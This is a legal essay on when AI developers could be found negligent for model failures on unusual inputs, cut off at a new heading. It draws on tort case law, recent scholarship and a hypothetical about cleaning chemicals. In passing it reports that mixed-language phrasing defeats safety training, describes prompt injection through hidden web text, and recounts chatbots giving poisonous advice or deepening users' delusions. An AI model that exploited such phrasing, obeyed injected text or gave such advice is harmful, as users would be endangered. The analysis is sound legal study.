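# Which AI failures on strange inputs count as foreseeable for developers

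## How a negligence claim works and what makes an input strange

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that a company trains on an enormous body of text and people use for almost any task, from writing software to asking about a rash. The company that trains and releases the model is its developer, and a business that builds the model into its own product or service is a deployer. A model sometimes receives a strange input, one unlike the inputs that dominated its training and testing. If the model's response leads to an injury, the injured person may sue the developer. The outcome will often depend on reasonable foreseeability, that is, whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated the risk.

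A negligence claim falls under tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property. The usual remedy is money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, so the same facts can lead to different results in different states. Negligence, the tort of causing harm through carelessness, matters most for AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale legal scholar Ramakrishnan, describes it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

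### The parts of a negligence claim

The plaintiff, the person suing, has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Some textbooks list four parts, and others list five because they split causation in two, as CALI's *Introduction to Negligence* explains. The split is useful here because foreseeability governs one half of causation and has almost no role in the other.

Duty is the obligation to take care towards people like the plaintiff, and a judge decides whether it exists. It usually does when the injury is physical. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, tells students to start by assuming a duty unless a special rule removes it. The injured person need not have dealt with the developer directly. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case against a car maker, a manufacturer's duty has extended beyond the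 buyer to others whom its carelessness would foreseeably injure.

Most states consider foreseeability at this early stage, when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, and lawyers have argued about that for a century. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a bystander some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to her. The dissenting judge would have left foreseeability to the jury as part of proximate cause. Abungu (2026) reports in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts in Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky have since removed foreseeability from duty, but most states have not followed them. This matters to developers because a judge can end the case before a jury hears it where foreseeability is part of duty.

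Breach is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. In the United States a jury normally decides whether there was a breach, although a judge can decide if the evidence leaves nothing to dispute. In England a judge sitting alone decides nearly every negligence case. American law students learn that a defendant is in breach if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution the defendant did not take, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the severity of that harm. Suppose a filter for dangerous chemical advice would cost a developer $200,000 a year, and that without it there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a $3 million injury. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, so a reasonable developer would install the filter.

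That calculation includes only harms that the defendant knew about or should have known about at the time. Lawyers call what a defendant should have known "constructive knowledge". Juries are not supposed to reason backwards from the accident, and at this stage most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they created the same risk.

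The jury also decides factual cause. The plaintiff must usually show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, which means naming a precaution the developer should have taken and showing that it would have prevented the injury. Foreseeability plays no part in this, though the proof may be hard. A plaintiff who claims the developer tested too little must persuade the jury that more testing would have caught the failure and that the developer would then have fixed it.

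Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough tied to the wrong. English lawyers call this remoteness, and the American Restatement, an influential summary of the law, calls it scope of liability. The main test is foreseeability, which the jury applies. According to Lewis & Clark Law School, a reasonable person must have been able to foresee harm of the same general type, to a class of people that includes the plaintiff. The precise manner of the accident need not be foreseeable, though some aspects of it probably must be. The extent of the injury need not be foreseeable. A later act by someone else, called an intervening act, does not end the defendant's responsibility if an act of that general kind was foreseeable.

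Abungu describes a less forgiving doctrine, under which a claim can fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. But in the case Abungu cites for this, the court ruled for the plaintiff. A collision sent a railway engine around a circular track, where it injured a passenger in a second crash, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable. Much of the argument over strange inputs will concern how closely a developer must have foreseen the chain of events, and whether foreseeing the type of harm is enough.

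The last element of a negligence claim is damage. The jury decides whether the plaintiff suffered harm, and the judge decides whether the law recognises that kind of harm. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify. Purely financial loss and stand-alone emotional distress qualify only in narrow circumstances, so negligence law leaves some harms caused by AI uncovered. In Ramakrishnan's example, a sales agent built on a model malfunctions and defrauds a customer. The customer would recover nothing under existing negligence law, even if the developer was careless.

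Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable even if it was careful. The plaintiff has to prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect actually and proximately caused an injury. Courts use several tests for a defect, and some of them consider foreseeability when assessing warnings and misuse. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, so it is unclear whether strict liability applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts that the claims included both negligence and product liability. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce an appellate ruling on whether software is a product.

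### Why a model can fail on an input its developer never saw

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and nobody writes a rule for each possible question. The developer first trains the model on much of the text on the internet, then, in a phase called post-training, gives it selected tasks and rewards the outputs the developer wants. If an assistant tends to warn people about dangerous fumes, the tendency usually comes from this training rather than from a line of code that checks for bleach. The model will return an output for any string of characters, including strings very different from every training example, but nothing guarantees that it will still give the warning in response to those strings.

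Older commercial AI had a smaller version of this problem. The developer of a model that diagnoses diseases from scans can say roughly what its inputs will look like, but a general-purpose model receives whatever people type. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, call a gap between post-training and real use inevitable, and the resulting failures relatively poorly understood. They devised a way to construct language models that are designed to succeed on their training tasks and fail elsewhere. The researchers say these constructions may not look much like failures that arise naturally. Their work therefore shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

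*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a small case. Researchers trained a model to apply a letter-shifting rule twice in a row. When they asked it to apply the rule once, it still wrote out two steps and ended on the wrong letters, although the right ones appeared in the middle of its working. Changing the prompt's format also produced answers that looked plausible in each part but were wrong as a whole. In everyday use, a mere trick question can cause an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead, which may be rare in training and may mislead certain models. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), performance can drop abruptly when the input switches language or uses very specialised jargon.

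Safety behaviour has the same weakness. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes tests of code-mixing, which means blending two languages in one sentence. Harmful requests succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in plain English and about 69 per cent of the time in mixed-language paraphrases, with rates above 90 per cent in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The suggested explanation is that the model's attention shifts from words such as "violence" to harmless fragments nearby. The weakness also appeared in messages written by ordinary users, so it is not limited to deliberate attacks. A lightweight repair that did not require full retraining recovered about 80 per cent of the lost safety, which makes B in the breach formula smaller. Because the tests used requests for harmful content rather than ordinary questions about cleaning, the results make it plausible but do not prove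 that odd phrasing would also suppress a warning about fumes.

A developer cannot inspect a model to find the inputs that will make it fail, because even its builders struggle to interpret the network's internal workings. Many legal scholars treat this "black box" as a reason to doubt that anyone could foresee a given failure. Abungu disagrees, arguing that developers chose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. Even without that argument, a developer can expect some inputs to get past its safeguards, though it may have little idea which ones.

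### Five classes of strange input

Strange inputs differ in who made them strange and why, and both points affect a legal claim.

Innocent oddities come from people who mean no harm but write or plan in ways the developer did not have in mind. Examples include dialect, mixed languages, outdated units and unusual projects. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet, read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he stayed for three weeks. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in 2026, none repeated the mistake.

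When a user is in distress, each sentence may be ordinary English, but the conversation departs from most training as the user slides into delusion or despair and the model goes along. The Florida suit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense bond with a chatbot. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, but there are now enough of them that a developer would have difficulty claiming such conversations were a surprise.

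Deliberate misuse covers users who want harmful help, whether they ask outright or disguise the request. The user's intent, rather than the text, distinguishes misuse from innocent oddity, since the mixed-language phrasing that a bilingual person writes without thinking can also disguise a harmful request. In a pending case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

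Third parties can also hide instructions in the web pages, emails and documents that many assistants read on a user's behalf, for instance in white letters on a white background. Engineers call this prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the hidden instruction as one stream of text and may follow the wrong one. Because the user has done nothing wrong and the culprit may be impossible to trace, the developer and the deployer are the obvious people to sue.

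When a model controls a machine, its input is whatever the cameras and sensors detect, which can include unusual physical scenes that nobody arranged. Abungu imagines a home agent that switches on an electric stove while the resident sleeps, igniting something flammable nearby. The fire starts without anyone reading a wrong answer and acting on it, so the user's common sense offers no protection.

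### The cleaning-products example

Household chemicals make a good test case because the danger is well known. The London Fire Brigade's *DIY cleaning cocktails putting Londoners at risk* (2025) reports that its crews had attended more than 150 dangerous reactions between cleaning chemicals since 2023. AI assistants have also given dangerous advice about these chemicals. Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* reports that ChatGPT suggested cleaning some bins with a mixture that included vinegar and, optionally, bleach, which together give off chlorine gas. It retracted the suggestion when the user objected. Amazon's Alexa recommended bleach and then vinegar for mould to a reporter for WAKA's *What The Tech*, with no warning. Neither of these users had entered anything odd, but customers of a New Zealand supermarket had. The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner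 app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine* reports that the supermarket's meal planner produced a recipe for chlorine gas after customers entered household items that were not groceries.

In a hypothetical case, a developer offers a general-purpose assistant to the public. When people ask in standard English about combining two common cleaning products, the assistant normally warns them not to. One user asks a cleaning question in a mixture of regional dialect, old units such as gills, and symbols in place of some words. The developer's tests included no messages in this form. Instead of warning the user, the assistant advises combining the two products, and the user does. The fumes would make most people cough, but this user has severe asthma, which the message did not mention, and nearly dies.

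Those facts raise these legal questions:

- Must the developer have been able to foresee this reply to this message, or is it enough that it could foresee an assistant giving advice that poisons someone?
- Would reasonable testing have revealed that the warning disappears when the phrasing is odd enough?
- The user did the mixing. Does that end the developer's responsibility, and would the answer change if a third party had planted the advice?
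- Does the developer pay for a near-fatal asthma attack, or only for a cough?
- If the assistant counts as a product, was it defective, and was a message like this one a use that the developer should have expected?
- Could a developer sued in Europe escape by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time?
- Can the user win on the bare fact that the assistant gave plainly dangerous advice, without proving that anyone could have foreseen it?
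- Suppose the developer had published a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and limits, and had noted in it that safety warnings weaken in dialect. Does the note prove that the developer foresaw the harm, or does it help the developer by showing care?

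## Must a developer foresee the exact failure or only the type of harm?

The usual rule is that the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but need not have foreseen the exact way it came about. The rule does not define how broad a type is, and a lawyer can describe almost any accident narrowly enough that nobody could have predicted it, or broadly enough that anybody could have. In the cleaning-products example, the developer's lawyer will say, correctly, that no one could have known that a message with measures in gills and symbols in place of words would lead the assistant to recommend that particular mixture. The user's lawyer will say, also correctly, that everybody knows AI assistants sometimes give dangerous advice.

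### Five accidents

Until 1961, English law followed *Re Polemis*, a 1921 decision that made a careless defendant liable for all the direct consequences of the carelessness, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* ended that rule in a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. In 1951 the engineers of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into the harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager made enquiries, was satisfied that the oil would not burn on water, and let the welding continue. Hot metal fell onto floating cotton waste, the oil caught fire and the wharf burned.

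The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, and it did. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, held that foreseeable fouling was not enough to make them pay for the fire. It considered it unjust to make someone whose carelessness foreseeably causes trivial damage pay for grave damage that nobody could have foreseen. A later judgment in the free legal archive BAILII states the test: the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". Fouling and fire were different kinds of damage. The outcome depended as much on evidence about what people knew as on this rule. In a second lawsuit over the same fire, different evidence persuaded the Privy Council that a competent ship's engineer would have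 recognised a small but real risk of fire, and the defendants lost.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that English courts follow, came two years after the first decision. Post Office workmen left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps nearby. A boy went exploring and knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The Scottish courts rejected the claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion.

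On appeal to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, the two sides disagreed about how to describe the accident. *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 note in the *Sydney Law Review*, gives their arguments. The boy's lawyer said that a lamp was a known source of danger and that the accident fell within the risk it created. The other side admitted that minor burns were foreseeable but said that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything one would expect of a small naked flame. The boy won. Lord Reid reasoned that the workmen owed a duty, that the accident would not have happened if they had fulfilled it, and that the injuries were burns, which one would expect from a lamp in a child's hands. The burns were worse than anyone would have expected and came about in a surprising way, but neither point was a defence. Lord Reid kept the limit from *Wagon Mound* that defendants are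 not liable for an injury of a different kind from the foreseeable one.

The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result soon afterwards in *Doughty v Turner*. A factory worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of molten cyanide. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. The heat had released water from the cover and turned it to steam, a reaction that nobody in the industry knew about at the time. Doughty argued that anyone could foresee a splash from a falling cover and that the eruption was only a larger splash. The court instead treated the eruption as a separate danger and ruled for the employer.

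*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile by looking at the injuries. In both cases, burns were foreseeable and an unexpected physical process caused them. The difference lies in how the judges described the danger. In *Hughes* they described it as a paraffin lamp, which can cause a small fire or a large one, while in *Doughty* they described it as a splash, which does not include a chemical eruption. If the court in *Doughty* had described the danger as hot liquid escaping from a vat, Doughty would probably have won.

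Later English courts have tended to follow *Hughes* in personal injury cases. Abungu notes that they often apply tests friendly to claimants in these cases, and cites *Jolley v Sutton* (2000) among others. In *Jolley*, a council left a rotting boat on its land, and two boys jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that a child might fall through the rotten planks. The House of Lords held that it was enough that the council could have foreseen children meddling with the boat and getting hurt.

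The American case is stranger, but the court found it easier to decide. In *United Novelty v Daniels*, a worker was cleaning a machine with gasoline in an eight-by-ten-foot room with a gas heater and a pilot light (Abnormal Use, *The Flaming Rat Case*). Gasoline dripped onto a rat inside the machine, the rat ran towards the heater, and the explosion killed the worker. His family won at trial and the employer appealed (Fletcher Law Office, *Rat on Fire*), but the Supreme Court of Mississippi upheld the verdict in 1949. Gasoline vapour near an open flame is an obvious danger, and the employer did not need to foresee that a rat would bring the two together.

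### The cleaning-products failure at four levels of detail

A court could describe the assistant's failure in any of these ways, from the narrowest to the broadest:

- This exact string of dialect, old units and symbols leads the assistant to recommend this mixture.
- The assistant's safety warnings disappear when a user phrases a question oddly enough.
- The assistant gives advice about household chemicals that poisons someone.
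- AI does unexpected things.

None of these cases requires a defendant to have foreseen anything as specific as the exact string. That would be like requiring the Post Office to foresee how paraffin would vaporise in a manhole, or United Novelty to foresee the rat. Even the employer in *Doughty* won on the broader ground that nobody knew this material could erupt at all.

*Doughty* is the developer's best case, and it supports describing the failure as the loss of a warning under odd phrasing. The developer would say that it foresaw ordinary wrong answers and guarded against them, as a factory might guard against splashes, but that the effect of strange phrasing was a separate danger hidden inside the model. The weak point in this argument is that nobody knew about the reaction in the vat, whereas researchers have published evidence that mixing languages can defeat a model's safety training.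 Those tests used harmful requests, so the developer could still argue that the loss of an ordinary warning was new. But that will become harder to argue as such research accumulates, and a developer could lose even in a court that required the failure to be foreseeable in this much detail.

*Hughes* and *Daniels* support describing the failure as poisonous advice. That description covers a familiar danger and the injury it usually causes, and treats the odd phrasing as a detail of how the injury happened. *Wagon Mound* supports it too, because the test there is whether the kind of damage was foreseeable, and chatbots had already recommended mixing bleach with vinegar in response to ordinary questions. A developer that knew of those incidents could hardly say that poisoning was a different kind of harm from the one it should have expected.

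No case supports treating "AI does unexpected things" as a foreseeable type of harm. The *Wagon Mound*'s engineers knew that spilled oil causes some kind of damage, but the Privy Council held that this did not make them liable for every kind. The Mississippi court relied on gasoline and an open flame, which is much more specific than saying that workplaces are dangerous. If a description names neither an injury nor a source of danger, a court has no type of harm to compare with what happened.

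### Foreseeability at the duty stage in American courts

In the United States, the level of description can also determine whether a jury hears the case. A judge who treats foreseeability as part of duty, as the majority did in *Palsgraf*, may accept the developer's narrow description and dismiss the claim. In a 2011 survey of case law from every American jurisdiction, which Abungu summarises, the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi found that courts almost everywhere considered foreseeability when deciding duty and often called it the most important factor.

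Courts agreed much less about what the defendant must foresee. In nearly equal numbers, they emphasised the foreseeability of the harm, of harm to this plaintiff, of the risk, or foreseeability in general. Most looked at the particular injury or risk in the case before them. Others said they asked whether the defendant had created a class of risk that included the injury, but they often examined the particular facts to see whether the injury fitted the class. Only a handful consistently asked whether the conduct created some broad range of risk, and left the plaintiff's own injury for proximate cause. Courts in at least 36 jurisdictions also named public policy as a central factor, which gives a judge another reason to find no duty.

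Abungu finds that little has changed since 2011, although Kentucky (2013) and New Mexico (2014) have joined Arizona and Wisconsin in removing foreseeability from the question of whether a defendant owes a duty of care. The courts and scholars who favour the change say that judges misuse foreseeability at this stage, and that it depends so heavily on facts that juries should decide it. Kentucky's courts were particularly concerned that judges were ending too many cases by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

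Some other states reach a similar result through presumptions instead. Oregon's courts in effect presume foreseeability when they decide duty, and courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there is a strong reason of policy or principle against it. New York's courts, however, look closely at the relationship between the parties, the nature of the harm and the setting. The user with asthma would therefore find it hardest to get to trial in a state like New York, where the developer could argue beforehand that nobody could have anticipated this response to this message.

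### The argument for a general description

Several scholars think courts should describe AI risks in general terms. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, divides the risks into malfunction, misuse and misalignment, where a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Lior sees little difficulty with malfunction, since people expect a malfunctioning machine to cause damage. The cleaning-products failure looks like a malfunction, so it should be one of the easier cases. Misalignment is harder because experts predict it in general but cannot say what form it will take.

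Lior's argument for dealing with that problem has four premises:

1. Developers know that misalignment is a problem inherent in the technology.
2. They choose to sell the technology anyway.
3. Existing law does not fix a level of generality. The American Restatement leaves the choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.
4. If courts chose a narrow description, developers could always say that the latest failure was new, and liability would no longer give them a reason to be careful.

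Lior concludes that courts should describe the risk at a high level of generality, and that they can do so without changing the law.

The premises about knowledge and choice are correct, but they don't establish negligence on their own. Car makers know that some of their cars will crash, and that alone doesn't make selling cars negligent. A developer that foresaw a general risk is negligent only if it also failed to take a reasonable precaution against it. The premise about deterrence is stronger. A general-purpose model can receive so many different inputs that almost every serious failure will be new in some detail, and a rule that excused failures for that reason would excuse most of them.

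Abungu reports similar views from two other legal scholars, neither of whom departs far from *Hughes*. In a proposal about proximate cause, Gabriel Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Maarten Herbosch, who takes a law and economics approach, thinks a claim can succeed as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch wants targeted refinements to negligence law rather than a new system.

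Abungu thinks these arguments establish that unpredictability should not defeat a claim, but do not fully explain why the law should respond to unpredictable technology by widening foreseeability rather than narrowing it. Abungu argues that developers are responsible for the unpredictability and so should not be able to use it as a defence. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem. In an example Abungu takes from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, the designer of a coffee machine specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and ignores where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers specify what they want a model to achieve and let training determine how it does so. They could use simpler methods that people can inspect, such as decision trees or hand-written rules, but prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more.

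Abungu accepts that there is some force in the defence that opacity is a property of very complex systems, but replies that developers still decide to build such systems and to ignore known risks. Abungu also argues that although companies spend heavily on making models interpretable, they do this after the fact and give it a lower priority than performance. Building models this way is not reasonable just because the whole industry does it, since courts have often held that an industry's customs fell short of proper care.

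These replies don't change the fact that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose assistant out of a decision tree. A company that wants to offer one without using an opaque model will usually end up with no product, or a much less useful one. Using an opaque model is still a choice, but a court that blames the developer for it has to consider what people would lose without the product. The argument for blaming the developer is stronger for smaller decisions, such as whether to let a model control a stove without supervision or whether to add a separate check on its advice about chemicals.

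Abungu also points to American cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct had made the plaintiff's case hard to prove. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction, and the injured man could not show whose shot had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. The analogy is imperfect because the uncertainty in *Summers* was about who caused the injury, while the difficulty with AI is often determining what anyone could have predicted beforehand.

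The proposal is narrower than the argument, since it applies only to personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. When a court decides duty, any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent would count as foreseeable. States that already presume foreseeability would change nothing. States that presume a duty but allow policy exceptions would keep those exceptions for extraordinary situations, such as a serious threat to national security. States like New York would replace their detailed inquiry with the general category. The rules on breach and proximate cause would stay the same in every state.

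In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. In a state where courts examine the particular facts, the developer could argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between its agent and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under the proposal, the judge would ask only whether a malfunction or something similar had injured a person, and the jury would decide whether the developer had been careless. The proposal would not strictly cover the cleaning-products assistant, which only gives advice. But a court that accepted the proposal's reasoning would have little cause to limit it to agents, since the assistant is opaque for the same reasons.

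The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty altogether. They say that doing so imposes an unreasonable burden, and that people cannot take precautions against something they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that the prospect of more trials might encourage developers to build more transparent systems. The first reply is convincing. The second is a guess, and Abungu offers no evidence that companies would do this rather than, say, buy more insurance.

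### Does a general description make everything foreseeable?

If a developer only has to foresee that AI may injure someone, then every injury by AI is foreseeable and the requirement excludes nothing. Lior comes close to this position. To show that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable, Lior cites a well-known thought experiment in which a machine instructed to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the planet's resources. If a thought experiment is enough to make a harm foreseeable, it is hard to think of a harm that would be unforeseeable.

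Lior replies that proximate cause is flexible and has always worked as a safety valve, so judges and juries can be trusted to exclude absurd claims. That may be true, but it gives them no guidance on which claims are absurd. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, cited by Abungu, think it is unclear how courts will decide whether an AI injury was foreseeable. Weil's "general risk" and Herbosch's "category of harm" have the same weakness, since a lawyer can define a category as broadly as they like.

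Abungu has a better answer to the fear of unlimited liability. The broad category would apply only to duty and only to personal injury, and the developer could still show the jury that it took reasonable care or that the harm was too remote. But this postpones the question of how to describe the harm, because the jury must still decide what type of harm was foreseeable when it considers proximate cause. Abungu would not change the law on proximate cause, so a claim could still fail because the chain of events was unexpected.

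A more useful limit depends on what the developer did wrong. The American Restatement confines liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. United Novelty was careless because gasoline near a flame may explode, and an explosion followed. A jury might find the cleaning-products developer careless because it had no check on dangerous advice about chemicals. The purpose of such a check is to keep people from poisoning themselves, so the type of harm is poisoning, whatever the message looked like. If the same message had led an assistant with access to the user's accounts to cancel an order of insulin, the missing check on chemicals would not make the developer liable. The user would have to identify another precaution the developer should have taken and the danger it was meant to prevent.

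The broadest description, "AI does unexpected things," is a problem because the only precaution that follows from it is not releasing the model. A plaintiff can argue that the developer shouldn't have released it, but would have to show that the expected harm from the whole product outweighs its benefits, which is much harder than showing that it needed a filter.

### The English Legal Statement of 2026

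*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement from July 2026, sets out how English courts would probably deal with unintended harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It does not bind any court, but it may still carry weight. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported its drafting, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

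The Statement treats AI as covered by the existing law of negligence, but it is fairly protective of developers of general-purpose models, which it calls foundation models. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Statement concludes that such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm resulting from "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses" of its model. These models have so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any particular one was foreseeable. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that a foundation-model developer may still owe a duty where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm.

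This test concerns the use, not the input or the response. Someone who asks a public assistant about cleaning is using it in an ordinary way, however odd the spelling. The wide range of possible uses would help a developer if somebody had connected its model to the controls of a chemical plant, but it would not help much in the cleaning-products case. That developer also offers its assistant directly to the public, so it resembles what the Statement calls an application developer. According to A&O Shearman, an application's maker can have a duty of care when it knew, or ought to have known, that its product would probably make harmful mistakes and that the people relying on it would struggle to notice them. The Statement's example is a tool that helps radiologists read scans, and a person cleaning a bathroom is less able than a radiologist to notice a mistake.

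According to the Statement, a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The general phrase "of the kind" is close to the language of *Wagon Mound* and *Hughes*. The Statement is more specific on breach. Mandagere reports that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict, which sounds more like *Doughty*.

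The two passages can be consistent, because whether the manner of failure matters depends on the precaution. A developer that could not have predicted that dialect would affect warnings may not have been careless in leaving dialect out of its tests. But a filter that checks the assistant's answers for dangerous mixtures does not depend on how the user phrased the question, so the developer only had to foresee that the assistant might recommend a dangerous mixture to see the need for the filter. If courts applied the passage about programmers to every precaution, they would require foresight of the exact accident when deciding breach, even though *Hughes* rejected that requirement for remoteness.

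The Statement's reliance on the breadth of a model's uses also conflicts with Abungu's argument. The more things a product can do, the easier it is for its developer to say that it did not foresee a particular use. Yet the developer's decision to offer one product for almost everything is as deliberate as its choice of a neural network. English courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an unlimited class of people, but that reason for caution is weaker where the injury is physical and the injured person was using the product as the developer invited the public to use it.

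The phrase "insufficiently tested" is harder to defend. If it referred to the developer's own testing, a company could reduce its liability by testing less. That would contradict the rule of constructive knowledge, under which the developer should have known what proper testing would have shown. It would also be hard to reconcile with an example in Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (January 2026), in which a factory robot fails to recognise a wheelchair user and injures them. The draft suggested that a company that had skipped real-world testing would probably be negligent.

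The Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) refers to "inadequately tested downstream uses", meaning uses that other businesses devise for the model. The phrase is more sensibly read as allocating responsibility between the developer and the deployer than as excusing a failure to test. A deployer knows what it intends to do with a model and can test it for that purpose, while the developer may never hear of the project. It makes sense to expect the deployer to do that testing, and to hesitate before blaming the developer if it doesn't.

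Even then, the phrase should protect a developer only against failures that depend on what the deployer did. If a supermarket builds a meal planner and never checks what happens when a customer enters bleach as an ingredient, the supermarket is the obvious defendant. But if the underlying model omits warnings when users write in dialect, every product built on it has the same fault, and the developer is in the best position to find it. In the cleaning-products case, the developer released the assistant directly to the public, with no deployer in between, so nobody else could have tested it first.

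## What reasonable testing would have revealed about rare failures

In the cleaning-products example, the developer never tested a message that combined dialect, old units and symbols, but that doesn't settle whether it was careless. Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, the law treats a defendant as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed. A court therefore has to decide what a reasonable developer would have tested and what those tests would have shown. When a failure appears only once in many thousands of conversations, the answer depends partly on statistics.

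### What a competent developer ought to know

Constructive knowledge stops people from escaping liability through ignorance or stubbornness. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it and built a chimney inside the stack. It caught fire, and the court judged him by what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of whether he had used his own best judgement.

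When an activity calls for expertise, the law assumes that a reasonable person doing it has that expertise. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the second lawsuit over the Sydney Harbour fire, the Privy Council's decision depended on what "a properly qualified and alert chief engineer" would have realised. The ship's engineer ought to have known that furnace oil can burn on water, whether or not he did, and he probably ought to have known that it had happened before.

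By the same standard, a court would compare the developer with a competent developer of general-purpose models, one that follows research in the field. That research has found that mixing languages can defeat a model's safety training and that changing a prompt's format can cause a small model to make mistakes. Although neither finding was about cleaning advice, a competent developer would learn from them that the form of a message can change what a model does, and that tests in standard English may reveal little about how it responds to other kinds of English. It would also know that assistants had already recommended mixing bleach with vinegar.

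A developer can breach its duty of care even if it tests as much as other developers do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the cost of the cargo lost because the tugboat lacked one, and found a breach of duty. The paper argues that courts could also treat voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework published by the American standards agency NIST, as evidence of reasonable practice. English courts usually accept a practice that a responsible body of professionals supports, unless it doesn't stand up to logical analysis.

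Reasonable testing doesn't require a developer to try every method in every new paper. The tugboat's owner only had to buy a cheap device that already existed. A developer that ignored an expensive, unproven testing technique would have a much better defence than one that never ran its safety tests in dialect.

### When a reasonable person may ignore a small risk

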